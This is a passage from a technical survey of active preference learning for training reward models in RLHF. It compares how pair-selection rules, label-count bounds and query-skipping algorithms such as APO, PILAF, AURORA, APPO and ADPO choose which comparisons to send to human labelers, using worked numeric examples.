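where the confidence width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. The result is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero. With two standard errors as the width, the trade-off pair scores about 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. The politeness pair has a greater width but scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the other two pairs also score below zero.

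The politeness pair's interval runs from 1 to 7, so the proportion of people who prefer the first response could be from 73% to 99.9%. The first response is better at every point in that range. If the learner only has to name the winner, narrowing the interval cannot change its answer, so it can use its labels on other pairs. Neither the D-optimal nor the G-optimal criterion takes into account whether an interval lies entirely on one side of zero.

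Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every available pair correctly. They object to measuring only the reward lost by not choosing the best response, as Das and colleagues do, because a model can identify the best of three responses and still misorder the other two. But ordering every pair correctly requires resolving near-ties, which a developer who accepts a small loss of reward could ignore. Their guarantee also assumes that no pair has exactly equal rewards.

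The size of the margin also matters if the learner is training a KL-regularised policy. Suppose the base model writes only the two responses in the politeness pair, each half the time. At β = 1, the best policy chooses the first response with a probability between 73% and 99.9%, depending on the margin. At β = 0.1, that probability is above 99.99% across the margin's whole range, so the argument against asking again still holds.

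The formula for the confidence width assumes that earlier answers did not influence which pairs the learner chose, and an adaptive learner violates this assumption. Zhao and Jun offer the greedy rule as a practical heuristic and also present a more complex algorithm with a formal guarantee. That algorithm requests fresh labels for all its selected pairs at the end and fits the final model to those labels.

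### Label noise and ignorance

A learner that keeps ten plausible reward models can reach an average prediction of 50% in two ways. If all ten predict that people will split evenly between the two responses, the uncertainty is label noise, and the learner will learn nothing from the answer. If five models predict 95% for the first response and five predict 5%, a single answer would strongly favour one group of models. This uncertainty is mostly epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it.

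*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) separates the two with a rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The learner starts from a posterior, which assigns each reward model a probability given the labels so far. It then picks the comparison whose answer would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about the model. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

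To calculate the reduction directly, the learner would have to update its posterior for every possible answer to every candidate comparison. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that an answer carries as much information about the model as the model carries about the answer. The expected gain is therefore

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

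The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the learner knew the right model. In the ten-model example, the gain is zero when all the models predict 50% and 0.71 bits when they split into two groups. The following table shows the gain for each of the four pairs, assuming the errors in the two weights are independent and normally distributed.

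| Pair | Total uncertainty (bits) | Label noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pair | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| Politeness pair | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Trade-off pair | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy pair | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

Uncertainty sampling uses the first column and selects the paraphrase pair by a narrow margin, while BALD uses the last column and selects the trade-off pair. Houlsby and colleagues note that rules based on total uncertainty can repeatedly request labels near the decision boundary, where the labels are noisiest. For a language model, much of the labeling budget could go to pairs of nearly equivalent answers.

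Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, test a related rule called infomax. The policy generates many responses to a prompt, and several plausible reward models each predict the probability that one response beats the other in every possible pair. The learner picks the pair for which this probability varies most across the models. In the example, the standard deviation is 24 percentage points for the trade-off pair, 7 for the politeness pair, and less than 1 for the other two, so infomax picks the trade-off pair, as BALD does.

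All these calculations need a usable posterior. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) points out that exact sampling from it is intractable for almost all reward models of this size, so learners usually approximate it with an ensemble of small networks. If the ensemble members agree for reasons other than the data, the learner will treat uncertainty that more comparisons could reduce as label noise, and it will fail to request important comparisons.

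### Looking for the best response

Information gain gives equal weight to all knowledge about rewards. Suppose the learner has independent reward estimates for three responses to a prompt. Response A has an estimated reward of 3.0 and B of 2.8, both with a standard error of 0.5. Response C has an estimated reward of 0 with a standard error of 2.

Infomax compares B with C because the predictions for that pair vary by about 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for A and B. But C has only about a 6% chance of being the best response. Dwaracherla and colleagues identify a weakness of infomax here, which is that it can keep refining its estimate for a response the learner already has good reason to reject.

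Their alternative, double Thompson sampling, picks two responses that each have some chance of being the best. The learner works as follows:

1. Draw one plausible reward model at random from the posterior and take the response it scores highest.
2. Draw another model and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both models choose the same response, repeat the second step until they differ. After a fixed number of failures, pick the second response at random.

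In the example, a randomly drawn model ranks A first about 57% of the time, B 37% and C 6%. The learner therefore compares A with B in more than four out of five queries. It still includes C occasionally, in case C is better than estimated.

The learner can use this procedure to choose which responses to compare for a given prompt, but not which prompts to label. It may also repeatedly compare two excellent responses that differ very little, since both remain likely winners. This is sensible if the difference matters to users, but otherwise the labels have little effect on the final policy.

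### Choosing many comparisons at once

Developers usually send pairs to labelers in batches, and the highest-scoring pairs may be near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) found that scoring pairs one at a time with BALD led to redundant batches. The paper's learner adds a term to the score that rewards prompts whose features are far from those of prompts already chosen. It updates this diversity term after every choice within the batch, but its estimates of information gain stay fixed until the labels arrive.

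D-optimal design can account for redundancy without a separate term. In the example, the first label on the trade-off pair raises the determinant by 37%, but a second label on the same pair raises it by only 27%. The learner can therefore look for the set of pairs that together give the largest determinant.

Finding the best set exactly is impractical for a large pool, because the number of possible sets grows too quickly. Shen and colleagues start from the information matrix for the whole pool and keep the pairs whose removal would reduce the determinant fastest. This is quick to calculate, but two identical pairs receive the same score, so a batch can still contain both.

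### Choosing comparisons for the policy

Reward models are usually trained to improve a policy, and some of their errors affect the policy more than others. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) choose comparisons by their effect on a policy trained with DPO. Their learner changes how the policy generates the responses, rather than selecting comparisons from a pool.

Half the time, the learner samples both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it samples one from an optimistic variant of the policy, which is further from the base model in the direction training has already taken, and one from a pessimistic variant, which is part of the way back toward the base model. To sample from either variant, the learner combines the raw scores of the policy and the base model at each token. With β = 0.1, the optimistic variant uses 1.1 times the policy's score minus 0.1 times the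 base model's, and the pessimistic variant uses 0.9 times the policy's score plus 0.1 times the base model's.

This scheme addresses a mismatch between DPO's training loss and the objective that developers care about. An update that improves the true objective is proportional to the error in the predicted margin, while a DPO update is proportional to the error in the predicted probability. If the policy predicts a margin of 0 and the true margin is 1, the probability is off by 23 percentage points. If it predicts 3 and the true margin is 4, the probability is off by only 3 points. DPO responds much more weakly to the second error, although both margins are off by 1.

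To correct this, the theoretical version of PILAF gives each pair a weight proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) relative to ordinary sampling, where p is the policy's current prediction. The weight comes from its sampling probabilities combined with a small adjustment to the loss. A pair with a predicted margin of 3 gets about 5.5 times the weight of a tie. Feng and colleagues prove that DPO's update then points in the direction that improves the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. The practical version approximates this weighting and drops the adjustment to the loss.

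PILAF gives extra weight to pairs with large margins, even though Feng and colleagues show in the same paper that a single answer is most informative when the two responses are similar in quality but would change the model in very different ways. Lopsided pairs provide less information per answer, and PILAF makes up for this by including more of them. In return, what the learner learns better matches what is needed to improve the policy.

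### Why some learners prefer large gaps

Other rules go further and select pairs with a large difference in predicted quality. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), the learner picks the pairs whose rewards, as implied by DPO, differ most. A two-stage version first keeps the prompts on which the policy's output is most uncertain, then applies the same rule to those. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a similar two-stage rule with random choice.

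Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs where the learner is confident but wrong. DPO multiplies each update by the probability the learner assigned to the wrong outcome. In the accuracy pair, the learner gives the first response a 99.97% chance of winning. If the person agrees, the multiplier is 0.0003, but if the person disagrees, it is 0.9997 and the learner makes a large correction.

If the prediction is well calibrated, that correction will almost never happen. The expected size of an update also depends on the length of the feature difference, which is 4 for the accuracy pair and 2.7 for the trade-off pair. Even with its longer difference, the accuracy pair would match the trade-off pair's average update only if people contradicted the learner about a third of the time. Muldrew and colleagues expect the rule to help most early in fine-tuning, when the policy's implied preferences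 are often wrong. The rule is much harder to justify once the confident predictions have proved reliable.

Another argument for large gaps does not depend on mistakes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) studies what a policy learns from contrasts between better and worse responses. Across 21 training datasets, the gains from preference tuning rose with the average quality gap, then levelled off. DPO could improve the policy even when the preferred responses came from models no stronger than the policy itself.

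*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two selection rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the learner considers plausible. In the example, this is the accuracy pair, whose gap has an upper limit of 8.8. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward models and pairs the highest-scoring response under one with the lowest-scoring response under the other.

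These rules conflict with near-tie selection because they use the comparison for a different purpose. A learner that needs to find out what people prefer should request a comparison of the trade-off pair, because it cannot predict the answer. If it needs clear examples of better and worse responses to train a policy, the accuracy pair may be more useful. The benefit then comes mainly from the contrast between the two responses, and the human answer adds little when the learner can predict it almost perfectly.

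In that case, the developer may not need a person to label every pair. A random sample of the confident predictions can show whether they are reliable. If people agree with all 300 sampled predictions, the disagreement rate on such pairs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If people often disagree, the learner has found the confident mistakes that Muldrew and colleagues wanted to correct.

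## How much can choosing the comparisons save in theory?

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a learner with a large loss that more careful selection would avoid. Their proof uses the pool described earlier, which has one odd prompt among many similar ones. An active learner finds the odd prompt almost at once, so selection saves nearly all the labels on this pool. Whether the result matters for ordinary training depends on how one measures the loss.

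### One odd prompt in 100,000

The pool has N prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the reward has two features. Let z again be the features of the better response minus those of the worse one. Das and colleagues choose

- true weights θ = α × (1/2, √3/2),
- z = (1, 0) for the N − 1 ordinary prompts, and
- z = (−1/2, √3/2) for the odd prompt.

The margin θᵀz is then α/2 on every prompt. Labels on ordinary prompts carry information only about the first weight, but the odd prompt depends mostly on the second. A learner that draws T prompts at random, with T far below N, fails as follows:

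1. It draws only ordinary prompts. This happens with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. All T labels favour the better response. The proof sets α = 2 ln(N − 1), so each label does so with probability 1 − 1/N, and all of them do with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. Because the labels are unanimous, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as it can. The fit limits the length of the weight vector to α, so it returns (α, 0).
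4. On the odd prompt, these weights predict a margin of −α/2. The policy picks the worse response and loses α/2 = ln(N − 1).

The whole chain of events has probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With N = 100,000 and T = 1,000, the learner fails at least 98% of the time and loses 11.5 units of reward on the odd prompt. Random sampling would need about 300,000 labels for a 95% chance of including that prompt at least once.

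The paper's own method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), needs two labels. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the largest standard error, so APO selects it next. If both labels favour the better response, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights exactly, because the two feature differences sum to (1/2, √3/2).

However, all of the random learner's loss falls on one prompt, so the average loss over the pool is 11.5/100,000, or about 0.0001. The theorem shows that choosing prompts at random cannot guarantee a good response to every prompt. It does not establish how often real prompt pools look like this one, and it gives no reason to expect a large average loss.

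Choosing prompts at random can do badly on average when the pool contains many unrelated rare cases. Suppose that a fraction q of prompts depends on a feature that the other prompts never reveal, and that missing the feature causes a loss of m on each prompt that depends on it. A random sample of T prompts misses the feature with probability (1 − q)^T, so the expected average loss is q(1 − q)^T × m. This is largest when q is about 1/T, where it comes to about m/(2.7T), or 0.004 for m = 11.5 and T = 1,000. If the feature is more common, the learner will probably see it, and if it is rarer, it hardly affects the average. A hundred such features, each relevant to one prompt in a thousand, would together add about 0.4 to the average loss.

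Results on average loss are more favorable to random prompts. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prompts are drawn at random from the distribution that defines the loss, and regret still grows only as log T. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes feature diversity, meaning that the sampled features vary by some minimum amount in every direction. The pool with the odd prompt almost violates this assumption, because the average squared feature difference in its least-covered direction is only about 0.0000075.

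### A guarantee for the worst prompt

For APO, Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt is, with high probability, at most of order

S^(3/2) × d × √(κ/T),

leaving out logarithms. S is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. Reaching a worst-prompt loss of ε therefore takes on the order of S³d²κ/ε² labels.

The proof starts from the final policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If that response is not the best one, the learner must have misjudged the margin between the two by at least the loss. A confidence set limits this misjudgement to a multiple of the pair's standard error, which is no larger than that of the pair APO requests, because APO always requests a label for the pair with the largest standard error in the pool. Each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction it measures, and there are only d directions, so the standard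 errors of the requested pairs shrink, and their average over T labels is at most of order √(κd/T). The argument fails with random prompts because the standard errors of the sampled pairs do not limit how large the standard error can be elsewhere in the pool.

This guarantee is too loose to explain APO's success on the pool with the odd prompt. People there prefer the better response with probability 1 − 1/N, so κ is at least about N. With κ = 100,000, d = 2 and T = 1,000, the factor √(κd/T) alone is 14, more than the 11.5 that the random learner loses.

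Active selection improves on random choice by covering directions that random comparisons rarely cover, as in the earlier example where only one comparison in a hundred involved politeness. With either method, halving the error takes four times as many labels, so active selection reduces the number of labels needed by a constant factor. That factor is about 100 in the example and close to 1 if random comparisons already cover all directions evenly.

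In the worst case, no way of choosing pairs gives a faster rate in the number of rounds, T. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies learners that can choose both responses in every round. For linear rewards, its algorithm's regret matches a known lower bound of order d√T, so average regret falls as d/√T. The faster 1/ε rates discussed earlier come from the KL penalty and do not need active selection.

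### Comparing with a close rival

The factor κ in APO's label count is about 22,000 if margins can reach 10. Das and colleagues believe some dependence of this kind is unavoidable when the loss is measured in reward instead of win probability. Other work shows that the learner's choice of which responses to compare matters a lot.

Suppose the current policy's response and a new response have rewards 6 and 7 above that of a typical base-model response. Against the base-model response, they win 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Telling which is better from these win rates takes about 7,500 labels for 95% confidence. In a direct comparison, the new response wins 73% of the time, and ten labels are enough. If the rewards are 10 and 11 above the base-model response instead, comparing each response with the base model's takes about 410,000 labels, while comparing them directly still takes ten.

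*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds an algorithm on this observation. The algorithm divides training into intervals, each with a fixed comparison policy. Each comparison pairs a response from the policy in training with one from the comparison policy. The training loss is DPO's with an added bonus for responses that might beat the comparison policy. At the end of each interval, the newly trained policy becomes the comparison policy for the next.

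Even a poor comparison policy helps the learner at first. If the best response would almost always beat the comparison policy's response, the learner can find one that beats it well over half the time, gaining a constant amount of reward. So if rewards span a range R, the comparison policy gets close to the best policy after about R intervals. From then on, win probabilities are a good guide to rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner's response leads the comparison response by at most 1 in reward, the reward it loses relative to the best response is at most 20R times the win probability it loses.

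The total number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially with R, and Xie and colleagues had left open whether any efficient algorithm could avoid this. The new bound shows that one can, but it is rarely smaller than the exponential bounds. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ does not fall below e^R until R exceeds about 21.5, where the odds of the best response beating the worst would be two billion to one. The algorithm receives prompts at random and the loss is averaged over them, so the whole improvement comes from the choice of responses.

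*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the sampling in earlier optimistic methods can make exploration inefficient. Its own algorithm, for single-prompt problems, has regret that grows polynomially with every problem parameter. In return, regret over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1, close to the usual 0.5, and 0.67 at β = 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that has the same rate and compares the current policy's response with one from the previous round's policy. It attributes the slower growth to the trade-off between maximising reward and staying close to the base model.

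Two papers from September 2026 give regret bounds that keep the √T rate and move κ into a separate term. For linear rewards, the bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues is of order 2d√T + κd³. The first term does not contain κ because the learner increasingly compares pairs of near-best responses, whose margins are close to zero, so p(1−p) is close to ¼. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct ratings.

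That holds for very large T. With d = 10 and rewards between −5 and 5, κd³ is about 22 million, and the first term exceeds it only after about a trillion comparisons. The true regret can be far below an upper bound. In simulations with ten features, 30 possible responses and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than three earlier methods. But the proof does not show that the reward range is harmless for the number of comparisons a developer could afford to label.

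Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, reach a similar result when prompts vary from round to round. They explain that both responses have to be good because a weak rival makes the outcome predictable, even if the other response is the best available. For linear rewards between −B and B, their regret is of order d√(BT) plus a one-off term of order d²B²κ², which is still exponential in B. They also point out that Chen and colleagues control regret in win probability against the comparison policy. Chen and colleagues' reward guarantee covers the finished policy but does not bound how much reward the learner loses while learning.

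### When most pairs are easy

The bounds so far hold for the hardest problem of a given size. Zhao and Jun instead derive a label count that depends on the pool at hand. Their learner has to predict the winner of every pair in the pool, and the difficulty of doing so is

ρ* = the smallest possible value, over λ, of the largest zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (θᵀz)² among the pairs.

Here λ gives each pair's share of the labels, and H(λ) = Σ λ p(1−p) zzᵀ is the average information per label. The ratio is the squared standard error of a pair's margin after one average label, divided by the squared margin. With the best shares, every margin is at least √(n/ρ*) standard errors from zero after n labels. If the pool holds a single pair with margin m, ρ* is 1/(p(1−p)m²), or about 4/m² near a tie, matching the earlier one-pair calculation.

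In the example with four pairs from the discussion of selection rules, suppose the true weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and the learner starts without labels. The best split gives about 77% of the labels to the trade-off pair and 23% to the politeness pair, and ρ* is about 22. Random choice gives all four pairs equal shares on average, and with equal shares the largest ratio is 67. Random choice therefore needs about three times as many labels as the best split.

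The best split depends on the true weights, which the learner does not know, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm approaches it in rounds. Each round estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose winner is already clear, and recomputes the shares for the rest. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels is at most of order ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus the labels used for warm-up and terms that keep the confidence bound valid.

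They also prove a lower bound. Any method that is wrong with probability at most δ on every problem of this kind needs on average at least

(8/κ) × ρ* × ln(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ comes from the largest true margin in the pool. Apart from logarithms and a fixed constant, the leading term of the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of κ/8. That factor is 2.8 if margins stay below 3, but 19 for a limit of 5 and about 2,750 for a limit of 10. The method is therefore close to optimal only on pools without very lopsided pairs.

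Zhao and Jun illustrate the possible saving with an example of d pairs. Each pair depends on its own feature, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. Every pair has margin 1 except the last, which has margin ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each pair with margin 1 needs about one label, and the last pair needs 1/ε².

A learner that always picks the pair with the largest standard error, as APO does, spreads its labels almost evenly. It therefore needs d/ε² labels in total to give the hard pair enough, as does random choice. With Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, the learner stops requesting labels for a pair once its confidence interval excludes zero, so it needs only d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000. With the constants from the proof and 95% confidence, it is about 173,000 instead of 9.7 million, a similar ratio. The ratio can never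 exceed the smaller of d and 1/ε².

Selection also saves labels only if the learner must identify the hard pair's winner. If a developer accepts a loss of 0.1 on any prompt, the learner can guess on that pair, and both methods then need about 100 labels.

The formal algorithm needs many more labels than the greedy rule. It begins with a warm-up whose length depends on the smallest p(1−p) in the pool, a value that must be known in advance. For the 100-pair example at 95% confidence, the warm-up formula gives about 240 million labels. In their own simulation, with 15 features, Zhao and Jun use 75 labels instead. The theory is more useful for predicting how label counts change with the pool than for deciding how many labels to buy.

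### Estimating from answers that guided the questions

An active learner uses earlier answers to choose later questions, which standard confidence formulas do not account for. This can bias its estimates heavily. For example, suppose people are evenly split between responses A and B. The learner asks one person, stops if A loses, and asks nine more people if A wins. Its estimate of the share who prefer A is 0% after a loss and averages 55% after a win, so the overall average is 27.5%, although the true share is 50%. The estimate is too low because the learner stops after an initial loss and never collects the answers that could correct it.

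A learner that drops pairs once their winner looks clear runs the same kind of risk. This is why the formal algorithm of Zhao and Jun ends by collecting answers for its whole design a second time. The fresh answers had no influence on the choice of comparisons, so the confidence formula applies to them. This doubles the main part of the label count. Zhao and Jun point out that many related methods avoid the doubling because they only have to identify a single winner, while theirs must return a reward model that works on every pair.

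The analysis of Das and colleagues needs no second collection, because its confidence set contains the true weights in every round with high probability, however the learner chose its questions. But the squared width of this set grows with the number of features d. With a fixed design, the squared width for one pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinct pairs. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the squared width, so with hundreds of features, collecting everything twice may take fewer labels than using the wider intervals.

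Practical versions usually ignore this problem. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and the simulated version of their formal algorithm both fit the model to the same labels that guided the selection. In a simulation with 100 pairs, the simulated algorithm separated more margins from zero than five other methods, including random choice, both with about 10,000 labels and with 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did much worse because it used its labels on near-ties that all shared one direction. The number of separated margins depends on estimated confidence widths that the paper's theorems do not cover for adaptively chosen data, so it is weaker evidence than a count of correctly predicted winners would be.

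### Known features, a correct model and independent noise

The theorems for linear rewards assume the features are fixed in advance. Das and colleagues suggest using the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. An active learner can find the odd prompt among 100,000 before anyone labels it only because its features are unusual. If the network maps the odd prompt to the same features as the others, its estimated standard error is no larger than theirs, so the learner won't prioritize it for labeling. Retraining the whole network also changes the features, so labels that covered every direction at the start may no longer do so.

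The theorems also assume that the true reward, or the true preference probabilities, belong to the family that the learner fits. Das and colleagues extend their method beyond Bradley-Terry to any known family of preference functions, if each prompt has one response that wins or ties against all the others. For Bradley-Terry preferences, this general version gives a loss of order κd/√T, which is worse than the specialised result by a factor of √κ. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the preference probabilities are themselves linear in known features, which Bradley-Terry probabilities generally are not. An appendix extends the theorem to other families.

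When the model is wrong, a design that would be ideal if it were right can do worse than random choice. Suppose the margins in a pool equal x², where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the learner fits a straight line. The most informative pairs for fitting a straight line are those at x = 0 and x = 1, and the line through these two points overestimates every margin in between. A line fitted to evenly spread pairs has one sixth of that line's average squared error. More labels at the two ends do not help, because only pairs between them would reveal the curve.

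Finally, each label has to be a new, independent draw from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the 100-pair example, the hard pair alone needs about 100 such draws, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A person who sees the same pair again will often repeat the earlier answer, so these labels have to come from many different people. Public datasets usually cannot supply them, because they record one fixed answer for each pair. A bias that labelers share, such as a preference for longer responses, does not average out. If the learner uses most of its labels on a few pairs, it will estimate the biased preference very precisely.

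## When can the learner do without asking a person?

The learners described so far choose which comparison to request, but they always request one. When a model serves users, prompts arrive in an order nobody controls, the model must answer them all, and people can judge only a few of the answers. So the learner must decide for each prompt whether a label is worth requesting.

Theorists model this as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner finds out only about the options it tries. In the dueling version it tries two options at once and learns which one wins, and in the contextual version the options depend on a context, which here is the prompt. Each round has four steps:

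1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner picks two responses.
3. It requests a label on the pair or declines to.
4. If it requested one, it receives the person's answer and updates its estimates.

Rounds without a label still count towards regret, so a learner gains nothing by declining and then answering badly.

### Three rules for declining

AURORA, the algorithm in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, requests a label only if the label could change its choice of response. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels so far reasonably well, and lists the response that each function scores highest. If the list contains a single response, AURORA uses it without requesting a label. Otherwise it draws two responses from the list and requests a label. It draws them at random until its estimated total loss reaches a limit of order √T, where T is the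 number of rounds, and then favours responses that score close to the top.

Ji and colleagues use an uncertainty threshold in their algorithm APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization). The learner picks one response at random as a baseline, then finds the response with the largest plausible lead over it. It requests a label only if

√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) > Γ.

Here z is the feature difference of the pair, and Σ is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs already labeled, plus a small constant term. Up to a constant factor, the left side is the standard error that Das and colleagues use to rank prompts, except that it doesn't account for how predictable past answers were.

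The version for language models, ADPO (Active Direct Preference Optimization), uses a simpler test. It queries a person only when the policy's own predicted margin between the two responses is smaller than a threshold γ, whichever response is ahead.

The following table applies the three rules to the four example pairs from the discussion of selection rules. APPO's threshold is a standard error of 0.5, and ADPO's is a margin of 1.3.

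| Pair | Estimated margin | Standard error | AURORA | APPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pair | 0.2 | 0.01 | Skip | Skip | Ask |
| Politeness pair | 4 | 1.50 | Skip | Ask | Skip |
| Trade-off pair | 0.5 | 1.25 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Accuracy pair | 8 | 0.40 | Skip | Skip | Skip |

AURORA skips the politeness pair because the first response scores higher under every plausible set of weights, while APPO requests a label for it because its estimate of the margin is imprecise. ADPO requests a label for the paraphrase pair because its test, like uncertainty sampling, does not separate label noise from epistemic uncertainty.

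### Why the questions run out

Ji and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, APPO's regret is of order d²/Δ and it requests on the order of d²/Δ² labels. The gap Δ is the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between the best response and any response that is not the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds.

The reason is easiest to see if every pair depends on just one of the d features. After n labels on a feature, the standard error of its weight is about 1/√n, so it falls to Γ after about 1/Γ² labels, and the learner stops asking about that feature. Across all d features, the learner stops asking after about d/Γ² labels.

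Most pairs mix several features, so Ji and colleagues need a more general argument. As in D-optimal design, each label increases the determinant of a matrix, here Σ, and so shrinks the set of plausible weights. Labeling a pair with standard error s multiplies the determinant by 1 + s². Since APPO queries only pairs with s above Γ, n labels multiply the determinant by more than (1 + Γ²)ⁿ. But feature differences have limited length, so the determinant cannot grow faster than roughly nᵈ. An exponential eventually overtakes any fixed power, so n can be at most about d/Γ², times a logarithm.

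The threshold Γ must also be low enough that the learner loses nothing by not asking. In a round without a label, the chosen response falls short of the best by at most 2wΓ, where w is the multiplier that turns standard errors into confidence intervals. Since w grows as √d, setting Γ to about Δ/√d keeps this loss below Δ. Every suboptimal response falls short by at least Δ, so the loss must be zero. With this Γ, the upper bound of d/Γ² on the number of labels becomes d²/Δ².

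A learner that requested labels for the first 10,000 prompts and then stopped would also have a fixed label count. But it could not correct its answer to a prompt like the odd one in the earlier pool if that prompt arrived after it had stopped. APPO would compute a high standard error for the prompt and request a label, no matter how late it arrived.

AURORA's guarantee covers more kinds of reward function and holds even when prompts arrive in the least favourable order. Its bound on the number of labels is of order A³d²/Δ² times the cube of a term that grows with log T, where A is the number of possible responses. For a linear reward, this term is also roughly proportional to d, so the full bound is of order A³d⁵/Δ². With two responses, ten features and a gap of 0.1, that is 80 million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

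APPO's label bound does not contain A, the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. However, APPO draws its baseline uniformly from all those responses, and its regret counts only the other response in each comparison. For a language model, the baseline would be gibberish, and comparisons with it would give the learner almost no information. APPO's guarantee avoids this problem by limiting rewards to a narrow range. In practice, the learner would need a short list of sensible candidates.

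### Putting numbers into the bound

| Features, d | Gap, Δ | d²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 1.7 billion |

A learner can always ask about every prompt, so the bound is informative only when it is smaller than the number of prompts. In a run with 200,000 prompts, ten features and a gap of 0.1, it limits the learner to queries on 5% of the prompts. With the same prompts and gap, the bound reaches the number of prompts at about 45 features. At 1,000 features it is 500 times that number, so it guarantees no saving.

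These figures leave out the constants in the proof. With ten features, margins of at most 1 and 95% confidence, including them raises 10,000 labels to about 38 trillion. Part of this increase is a factor of κ², which is about 26 for margins up to 1.

The number of labels needed is probably much lower than the bound in the table, especially for large d. At a gap of 0.1, 52.5% of people prefer the best response to its nearest rival, and identifying the preferred response in one such pair takes about 1,080 labels. If 1,000 features each needed a separate pair, the total would be about 1.1 million labels, almost a hundred times fewer than the bound. The bound is larger because its confidence intervals must hold for every direction at once, which adds a factor of d.

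### When the gap is close to zero

If the gap Δ is ten times smaller, the bound is a hundred times larger. APPO also has to know Δ in advance to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial may use additional labels.

Like Kang, they defend the assumption of a clear gap by arguing that people don't notice very small differences, and they count nearly equal responses as equally good. They cite UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses in which the smallest reward gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. That corresponds to a Δ of 0.05, which means 40,000 labels for ten features. But an AI model gave those ratings, and any scale with fixed steps has a smallest possible gap, so the figure may reflect the scale more than what users notice.

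The argument still works if the developer accepts a small loss. If the threshold keeps 2wΓ below a tolerance ε, every response given without a label is within ε of the best, whether or not a gap exists. The label count becomes d²/ε². This follows directly from APPO's proof, although the theorem covers only the case with a gap.

AURORA does not need the gap as an input. If Δ is tiny, it may query every prompt, but its regret still grows only as √T. For pools in which only some prompts have near-ties, another theorem gives a label bound that includes the square of the number of such prompts, divided by A. With 200,000 prompts and A = 20 candidate responses, this term alone reaches 200,000 when 2,000 prompts (1%) have near-ties.

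Some of this labeling is unavoidable. The paper proves that for any algorithm whose regret always stays within order √(AT), there is a problem on which it requests on the order of T labels. The gap in that problem is √(A/T), which is 0.01 when there are A = 20 responses and T = 200,000 prompts.

### Training on the model's own labels

In theory, APPO learns nothing from the pairs it skips, but ADPO also trains on its skipped pairs. If the predicted margin is larger than γ, ADPO labels the response predicted to win as the winner and uses this label in the ordinary DPO update.

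Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on two older seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-Beta and Zephyr-Gemma. They trained the first on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the second on 6,751 pairs from dpo-mix-7k. Both datasets already had labels, so a query meant looking up a stored label.

| Model | Method | Labels | Multiple-choice average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
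| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Zephyr-Beta | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.68 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 3.81 |

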